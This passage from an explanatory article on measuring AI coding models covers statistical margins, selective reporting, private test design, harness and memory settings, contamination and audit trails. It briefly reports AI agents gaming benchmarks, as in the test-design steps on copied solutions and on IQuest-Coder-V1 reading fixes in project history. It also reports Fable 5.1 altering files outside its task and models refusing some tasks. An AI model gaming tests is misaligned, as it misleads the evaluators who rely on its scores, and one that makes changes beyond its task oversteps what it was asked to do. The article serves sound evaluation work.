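The 23-point difference is now larger than the margin. A simpler check gives the same result. If the models were equally good, each would be equally likely to win any task where their results differ, and a split of 8 to 1 or more in either direction would happen only about 4% of the time.

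By the same arithmetic, readers can conclude little from GPT-5.5's gain of 4.6 points on Expert-SWE. If the two models' results were independent, the test would need about 750 tasks to distinguish a gain of that size from chance. Both models presumably took the same tasks, so fewer would be enough, but OpenAI published neither the number of tasks nor a margin of error. Cursor does warn that small differences on CursorBench may not be meaningful, but its leaderboard doesn't give the number of tasks, which readers would need to work out which differences those are.

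### Choosing which results to publish

If a new model is no better than the old one, about half of a developer's internal tests will still show a gain by chance, and the developer can choose which to report. Outsiders don't know how many tests the company ran, though they can sometimes see that one has been dropped. Expert-SWE was one of three coding benchmarks in the GPT-5.5 launch in April 2026, but the coding table in OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), published in July, doesn't include it. OpenAI may have had a harmless reason, such as replacing the test with a better one.

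A developer can also choose which models to include in a comparison. Ganhotra points out that Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.7 with results from an internal coding test that compared it only with Anthropic's previous model. Running rival models on long tasks is expensive but possible. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, it gave rival models' scores on an internal test of management consulting tasks.

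A company that reports results on its own test can leave out the most important comparison. Cursor launched its Composer 2 model in March 2026 with results from CursorBench. Within a day, a developer found a model name in Cursor's software showing that Composer 2 was built on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, according to Tech Newsday's *Cursor’s Composer 2 launch sparks scrutiny over undisclosed model foundation*. In *What Cursor Didn't Say About Composer 2*, cozypet points out that Cursor's chart of CursorBench results didn't include Kimi K2.5. Readers therefore couldn't see how much of Composer 2's performance came from Cursor's own training.

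Partners' praise is even harder to evaluate. In its GPT-5.6 launch, OpenAI quotes Cursor's president calling the model one of the strongest the company had tested on CursorBench, but gives no score. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI quotes a similar endorsement based on the "internal testing benchmark" of Devin's maker. Once a private test helps sell models, developers have a reason to care about it, and its obscurity protects it less.

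Companies can also be selective about public tests. Willison, a blogger, noted that OpenAI published its audit of SWE-bench Pro just before launching GPT-5.6, which scored 64.6% on that test, compared with 80% for Claude Fable 5. Other audits also found many faulty tasks, so OpenAI's criticism may be correct even if the timing suited the company.

Ganhotra proposes requiring the same audit trail for internal tests as for public ones. Developers would report how they reviewed the tasks, what unstated requirements the tests contain, how they limited leaks and how uncertain the score is. They could report most of this without publishing the tasks.

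### How to build a sound private test

A team that builds a test for its own use doesn't have to convince outsiders, but it can still mislead itself. The following steps deal with the main risks.

1. **Take tasks from real work.** Recent bugs and feature requests are a good start, in roughly the proportions in which they come up. If the originals contain private data, the team can do as Grab does and use redacted or synthetic cases that keep the difficult part of the work.
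2. **Prefer tasks without an existing answer.** The builders of DeepSWE commissioned new tasks instead of reusing finished pull requests, according to AI Engineer, so agents had no merged solution to find. A team can get the same benefit by testing agents on requests that its programmers haven't handled yet.
3. **Attack the grader before using it.** Lu and colleagues had each task's author try to pass with a deliberately wrong or incomplete solution, then write a valid solution that differed from the original. For the Django username bug, a patch that repairs only one of the two patterns should fail, and a patch that uses `\A` instead of `^` should pass. The unrepaired code should also fail.
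4. **Seal the environment.** The agent should get a fresh copy of the project with no later history, no access to the team's code-hosting account and no way to change the files that decide its score. If it doesn't need the internet, the team should block it. The prompt should also state which sources are off limits.
5. **Fix the rules in advance.** The team should choose the harness, effort settings, spending limit and number of runs before it sees any scores, then run every model on the same tasks. Thirty tasks are enough to reject a clearly unsuitable model. If two models disagree on a quarter of the tasks, it takes about 90 tasks for a ten-point difference to stand out from chance.
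6. **Read the work logs.** Superconductor found the copied solutions this way. Logs of passing runs can reveal hacks, and logs of failing runs can reveal unfair tests. If every model fails a task for the same reason, the task may be at fault.
7. **Keep some tasks in reserve.** A team that repeatedly adjusts its prompts to improve the score will gradually fit them to the test. A few tasks that it uses only for the final decision will show whether the improvements carry over. Before sending any tasks to a model, the team should also check whether its developer may store them or train on them.
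8. **Repair the test and rerun older models.** When METR (2026) updated the tasks it uses to measure how long a job AI can complete, it changed or removed some that were confusing, easy to hack or wrongly scored. It then recalculated the results for 14 models. A team that changes its tasks without doing this can't tell whether a new model is better or the test has become easier.

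## How should a claimed score for a new code model be read?

A company without its own test has to rely on published scores, usually those in a launch announcement. Ganhotra cites a survey of 100 chief information officers that found outside benchmark scores had become a routine part of choosing a model.

In the first week of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI released new models. These are the coding rows from OpenAI's table for GPT-6 Astra. The figures are percentages except in the last row, which is an index from Artificial Analysis.

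| Benchmark | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 57.9 | 55.8 | 52.6 | 19.1 | 37.3 | 44.5 |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 74.1 | 67.4 | 73.7 | 73.8 | 72.7 | 69.9 |
| FrontierCode 1.1 Extended | 64.5 | 63.6 | 63.6 | 56.3 | 60.6 | 64.9 |
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 53.3 | 50.9 | 53.4 | 43.6 | 47.5 | 53.5 |
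| Internal database migration tasks | 63.9 | 57.8 | – | – | 42.7 | 50.3 |
| Coding Agent Index v1.4 | 67.0 | – | 68.1 | 61.2 | 65.1 | 67.2 |

OpenAI calls Astra the best model for software engineering to date. Astra is first in three of the six rows. One of those is OpenAI's own test, and Astra leads another by 0.3 points.

### Who ran the tests

A launch table usually combines scores from several experiments. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, compared that week's four tables and found some of the same numbers in more than one. In the version Marie saw, the Terminal-Bench row of OpenAI's table repeated four figures from Anthropic's announcement. OpenAI seems to have revised the row since, because its score for Fable 5 now matches the public leaderboard.

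As Marie says, there is nothing wrong with quoting someone else's result if the test was set up the same way. That is hard to judge in the DeepSWE row. Astra's 74.1% and Gemini's 73.8% match runs by Datacurve, the benchmark's maker, according to LLM Reference's *DeepSWE 1.1*. Fable 5.1's 67.4% comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), and Anthropic's setup may produce lower scores than Datacurve's. LLM Reference also lists a 68.8% that Anthropic reported in July, apparently for Opus 5, which has 73.7% in OpenAI's table. If the 68.8% is for Opus 5, the difference in setup could be worth about five points, which would explain most of the 6.7 points by which Fable 5.1 trails Astra.

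Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3* reported the highest DeepSWE score that week, 75.4%. Tenten's *Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 75.4* (2026) reports that Meta ran its own model, took its rivals' scores from Datacurve's leaderboard and gave no margin of error. Meta used the same harness as Datacurve, which makes the comparison fairer than many, but its lead over the next model is less than two points.

Some copied or rerun figures differ far more. Marie found that Opus 5 scored 26.9% in Anthropic's table and 50.3% in Meta's on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows. Differences this large almost certainly come from the version or the setup.

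### Version, harness, effort and attempts

A benchmark's name means little without its version number. GPT-5.6 Sol scores 88.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in Meta's table and 37.3% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 in OpenAI's. Neighboring versions can also rank models differently. Sol was slightly ahead of Fable 5 on Terminal-Bench 3.0, 34.4% to 33.8%, but trails it by seven points on version 4.0.

OpenAI's table doesn't name the harness for its coding rows. Terminal-Bench's team ran several models on version 2.1, each with its developer's harness and with the team's own, Terminus 2. GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% with OpenAI's harness and 78.2% with Terminus 2, while Fable 5 scored 83.1% and 80.4%. The order of the two models therefore depended on the harness, although the margins of error were about two points. Raghavendra and colleagues also saw the order change on SWE Atlas, where GPT-5.4 was 1.6 points ahead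 of Claude Opus 4.7 when each used its developer's harness and 0.9 points behind when both used a minimal one.

The choice of harness sometimes makes little difference. GPT-6 Astra scored 87.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with OpenAI's harness, according to results listed by Terminal-Bench, and 87.3% with the Terminus 2 harness in a run by the testing company Vals AI.

Effort settings control how much a model thinks before it answers. Anthropic's July result on DeepSWE ranged from 57.7% at low effort to 68.8% at maximum. OpenAI's table gives each model's best score at any setting, which avoids comparing one model at full effort with another at half. However, this leaves out the cost of getting that score, and picking the best score favors lucky runs. If five settings were equally good and each score had an independent random error of 2 points, the best of the five would be about 2.3 points too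 high on average.

A higher effort setting can also lower a model's score. On FrontierCode, Fable 5.1 did best at medium effort. Anthropic explains that at higher settings the model made more small changes in files outside the task, such as adding a comment to a neighboring file, and the benchmark counts these changes as failures. Telling the model to be brief reduced the problem, but Anthropic reported its scores without that instruction.

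OpenAI ran Astra on FrontierCode with an added instruction to avoid "unrelated cleanup and unnecessary complexity." According to a footnote, the instruction resembles one in OpenAI's coding product, and OpenAI didn't optimize it for the test. That may well be true, but the instruction addresses the same fault for which Fable 5.1 lost points, and Astra leads Fable 5.1 by only 0.9 points on the Extended set.

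A score also depends on how many attempts the model gets. On SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without its source code, OpenAI reports 88.0% for Astra in one attempt and 99.2% within four. A single run is also imprecise. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus) collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that a model's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run was used. Anthropic averaged five runs for DeepSWE and 15 for Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, and gave a standard error of up to 2 points for the Terminal-Bench score. OpenAI doesn't give the number of runs for its coding scores.

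It also doesn't say whether agents could use the web. According to Epoch AI, they can't in Datacurve's runs of DeepSWE. On SWE-bench Pro, Cursor found that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 14 points lower without the web and the project history. Anthropic reports 81.2% for Fable 5.1 on that benchmark in an entry that doesn't mention web access, so the model could have looked up some of the solutions.

Testers sometimes leave tasks out, too. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified because of technical problems. A model that passed 334 of the 477 would score 70.0%, but its score on all 500 would be 66.8% if it failed the 23 missing tasks.

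### How much memory and time limits move scores

The machine that runs the test also affects the score. An agent that repairs software has to install packages and run tests, and it fails if the machine stops it for using too much memory. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* measured the machine's effect on Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores, after Anthropic noticed that its own scores didn't match the official leaderboard.

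Terminal-Bench 2.0 recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system had treated the recommendation as a hard limit and shut down any run that exceeded it, even for a moment. The leaderboard's system was more lenient. Anthropic then ran the same Claude model with the same harness under six settings, from the strict limit to no limit at all:

- Between the strict limit and three times the recommendation, crashes fell from 5.8% to 2.1% of runs. The score barely changed, because most of the runs that had crashed were going to fail anyway.
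- Between three times the recommendation and no limit, crashes fell by another 1.6 points, but the score rose by almost 4. With more memory, the agent could use approaches that hadn't been possible before.

In total, the score rose by 6 points without any change to the model. On one task, which involves fitting a statistical model, some AI models begin by installing a large set of standard data-science packages. Under a strict memory limit, this uses up the memory before they have written any code. Others write the mathematics themselves and need very little memory. A strict limit therefore favors models that use little memory, while a loose one favors models that use heavy tools well.

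The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory added 1.54 points over 227 problems. Anthropic found that the effect went in the same direction for several of its own models but didn't test others rigorously. It recommends doubting any leaderboard lead of less than 3 points until the testers have documented and matched their settings. By that rule, the DeepSWE scores of Astra, Opus 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Muse Spark 1.3, which all lie between 73.7% and 75.4%, are too close to show much about which model is better.

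A developer can also inflate a score by raising the benchmark's limits. Osmani says commenters suspect that Meta ran an earlier Muse Spark model on Terminal-Bench with raised limits and reported the result under the benchmark's usual name. Nobody has audited this, and Osmani presents it only as a reason for Meta to publish its settings.

The Terminal-Bench team used Anthropic's method for version 4.0. They ran the tasks with far more time, memory and processing power than necessary, then chose limits generous enough not to affect the score. Every task now has an eight-hour limit, which leading models rarely reach. Claude Sonnet 5, however, sometimes ran out of time. It used 21.6 billion tokens on the benchmark, compared with 6.5 billion for Opus 5.

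The team also fixed 19 tasks and removed eight. Two of the eight had become too easy, two had solutions on the web, models refused to do two others, and the last two had unresolved faults. Longer time limits and the removal of refused tasks may both have helped Fable 5 overtake GPT-5.6 Sol, though the team doesn't report the effect of each.

Version numbers now also show whether old scores still count. If the first number changes, testers must run the models again because the tasks or the limits are different. If only the second changes, they can regrade the existing answers, and if only the third changes, old scores remain valid.

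Gian Segato of Anthropic, who invented the method, also ran the calibration for Terminal-Bench. OpenAI and Anthropic are among the companies that fund the leaderboard's runs. The team handles every reported fault in public, so outsiders can at least check whether the changes favor a sponsor.

### Claimed scores and independent runs

The table compares scores from developers' tables with runs by other testers. Kimi K3.1 Pro is the only model with open weights, which anyone can download. Its first score comes from Amazon's launch table for Ergo, and its second from Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0*. The 68.8% is the July score that appears to belong to Opus 5.

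| Model | Benchmark | Developer's table | Independent run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | DeepSWE v1.1 | 74.1 | 74.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | DeepSWE v1.1 | 68.8 | 73.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 52.3 | 51.8 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 42.0 | 44.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.8 | 85.8 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 63.3 | 67.2 |

The independent score is higher in three cases, lower in two and identical in one, so these developers don't seem to have systematically inflated their scores. Astra's two scores may be identical because they come from the same run. The Kimi result put an open-weight model at the top of Artificial Analysis' ranking, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon (65.2%) and GPT-6.2 Astra (64.1%).

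Many claims have no independent run to compare with. LLM Reference lists DeepSWE scores of 64.6% for LongCat-2.5 and 65.6% for Nex-N2.5-Max, two other open-weight models, but both scores come from the developers. Alibaba tried two harnesses for Qwen3.8-Flash and reported the better result. With open-weight models, though, anyone with enough hardware can repeat the test later on the same model. The score of IQuest-Coder-V1 could be corrected after people noticed that the model had been reading fixes in the project history.

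Testers sometimes can't run the version that got the headline score. Meta got its best results for Muse Spark 1.3 from a "max" setting that it was still holding back for safety tests, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Says Muse Spark 1.3 Beats GPT-5.6 Sol at Coding* (2026). Artificial Analysis could test only the next setting down, which scored 61 on its general index, level with GPT-5.6 Sol and five points behind Fable 5.1.

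Safety filters cause a similar problem. Fable 5.1 refuses some tasks that touch on security or biology, and testers can have an older Claude model take over when it does. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes how testers of Fable 5 had to choose between measuring the model alone and measuring what a customer would get. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports a Terminal-Bench 2.1 score of 85.0% with help from older models and 79.0% if every run with help counts as a failure. Older models helped in 23 of 267 runs, and the scores imply that 16 of those passed.

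An independent run can reveal that a claimed score depended on a favorable setup or selective reporting. But it can't show whether the model has memorized the answers, because a contaminated model will get the same inflated score when it is run on the same test again.

### What developers disclose about memorization

A memorization screen checks for signs that a model has memorized particular test problems. In a footnote about Claude Opus 4.7, quoted by Ganhotra, Anthropic states that its "memorization screens flag a subset of problems" in SWE-bench Verified, Pro and Multilingual. A subset could be five problems or two hundred, so a reader needs to know how many were flagged and how the model scored on the rest.

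Suppose a model passes 400 of 500 tasks and the screen flags 50, of which it passed 48. Its score on the other tasks is 352 / 450 = 78.2%, compared with 80% overall. To check whether it still beats a rival, the tester must score the rival on the same 450 tasks. Even then, the comparison can be slightly unfair to the first model, because it passed most of the flagged tasks and might have solved many of them without memorization. A screen also misses whatever a model has learned but can't recite.

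OpenAI's April table for GPT-5.5 has an asterisk beside SWE-bench Pro, with a note that "labs have noted evidence of memorization." Later audits of the benchmark suggest that the warning was reasonable. It was also convenient for OpenAI, because Claude Opus 4.7 beat GPT-5.5 on that benchmark and the warning was too general for readers to correct either score.

OpenAI provided a more useful comparison for Astra by testing it on two versions of ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that models had read about the older flaws, so it built the second version from 20 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine from the previous three months. Astra scored 100% on the original and 39.0% on the new version, while GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 78.5% to 5.5%, or to 11.5% in a run that hit fewer limits. These drops don't measure memorization,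 because the new flaws may be harder and some may be impossible to exploit under the test's rules. Astra still scored well above Sol on both versions.

### Level, rank and usefulness

A launch announcement can claim that a model has reached a certain level (such as being able to exploit every flaw in a test), that it beats a rival, or that it will help with a customer's work. Astra's ExploitBench results support these three claims to different degrees.

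Anything that adds or removes points makes a claim about a model's level of ability wrong. Leaks and lenient tests raise the score, while unfair tests limit how high it can go. The claim also has to be about a version people can use. Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, and on Terminal-Bench 4.0 Mythos scored 60.9% and Fable 55.8%. Fable's score is the relevant one for most customers.

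For a claim about rank, errors matter only if they affect the models differently. Suppose that a model can solve a share s of the tasks without help and remembers the answers to a share m of them, spread evenly over easy and hard tasks. If remembering always leads to a pass, then

reported score = s + m(1 − s)

For two models that remember the same share, the difference between the reported scores is

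(1 − m)(s_A − s_B)

Contamination then raises both scores and narrows the gap between them, but doesn't change their order. With m = 0.2, true rates of 70% and 50% become reported scores of 76% and 60%.

This no longer holds if one model has memorized more of the test than the other, which can happen even if both trained on the same text, since larger models tend to memorize more. A newer model's training data can also include more discussion of a benchmark. Fable 5.1's knowledge, for example, extends to June 2026, nine months after the SWE-bench Pro paper's release. A developer that compares a new model with its predecessor on an old public test is therefore comparing models with unequal exposure to that test.

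A benchmark score is not enough to show that a model is useful for a particular kind of work. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) tested models on 21 real tasks in Ruby on Rails, a toolkit for building websites, with three runs per task. Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 each passed 58 of 63 runs and Fable 5 passed 57, although Fable 5.1 leads Fable 5 by 11 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0. The tasks may be too easy to separate these models on accuracy. But for someone who does this kind of work, the similar pass rates are more relevant than the Terminal-Bench gap, and price and speed matter more than accuracy in choosing between the models. The 63 runs cost $75 with Fable 5.1, $120 with Opus 5 and $146 with Fable 5.

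### A six-point lead that disappears

In this invented example, two models take a public test of 500 tasks and then a set of 300 new tasks that are equally hard. Each model can solve 60% of such tasks without help. Model A has memorized the answers to 100 of the public tasks, and model B has memorized 25. Each would have solved 60% of its memorized tasks anyway, so memory adds 40 passes for A and 10 for B.

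| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Public tasks it can solve without memory | 300 | 300 |
| Extra passes from memory | 40 | 10 |
| **Score on the public test** | **68%** | **62%** |
| New tasks solved | 180 | 180 |
| **Score on new tasks** | **60%** | **60%** |

A's lead on the public test would show up again if an independent tester repeated the test, and it would be large enough to stand out from chance if the models disagreed on a quarter of the tasks. But A is no better at repairing software. If both models had remembered 100 answers, both would have scored 68%, and the public test would have correctly shown them to be equal.

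New tasks are rarely exactly as hard as old ones, but that matters less here because both models take the same set. A small set is a bigger problem. If the models disagree on a quarter of the new tasks, it takes about 270 tasks to reduce the margin of error for the difference in their scores to six percentage points. Many refreshed tests have far fewer, so a lead that seems to vanish on 50 new tasks may still exist.

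### An audit trail for every score

Ganhotra's call for companies to document their internal tests is part of a broader rule proposed in November 2026, "no leaderboard without an audit trail." Under this rule, every published score would come with the same information about task reviews, unstated requirements, leaks and uncertainty. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, there would also be a second score for that part.

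Ganhotra gives the example of an engineering director who sees "70% on SWE-bench Verified" in a sales presentation and reorganizes a team around the model. The director doesn't learn that the model may have seen some of the tasks in training, or that the benchmark's creators have abandoned it.

Parts of such a trail already exist. Anthropic's system card gives the harness, effort and number of runs for Terminal-Bench 4.0. For DeepSWE, it also reports that some of Fable 5.1's failures were valid solutions that the hidden tests rejected. Anthropic was judging its own model there, and outsiders could check that judgment only with the transcripts.

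Publishing a full audit trail can leak answers. For example, a public note that the tests for the pylint task import a function called `get_annotation` would give future models the one detail that an honest programmer couldn't guess. Transcripts reveal even more, since every passing run contains a working solution.

How much publishing the details of an audit would reveal depends on the benchmark. The fixes for SWE-bench Verified and the public part of SWE-bench Pro are already on GitHub, so publishing OpenAI's verdicts on individual tasks would reveal little more and would let outsiders check its audits. For the commercial part of SWE-bench Pro, a single transcript could expose both a startup's private code and the answer to the task. The testers could instead publish the number of faulty tasks and the score with those tasks excluded, show the transcripts to an outside auditor, and release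 the rest when they retire the test.

The work is also expensive. Engineers spent 404 hours checking SWE-bench Pro for its second version. A large developer can easily afford that, but a university group that maintains a free benchmark may not be able to, so the rule would work better if companies that advertise with a score also paid for the audit.
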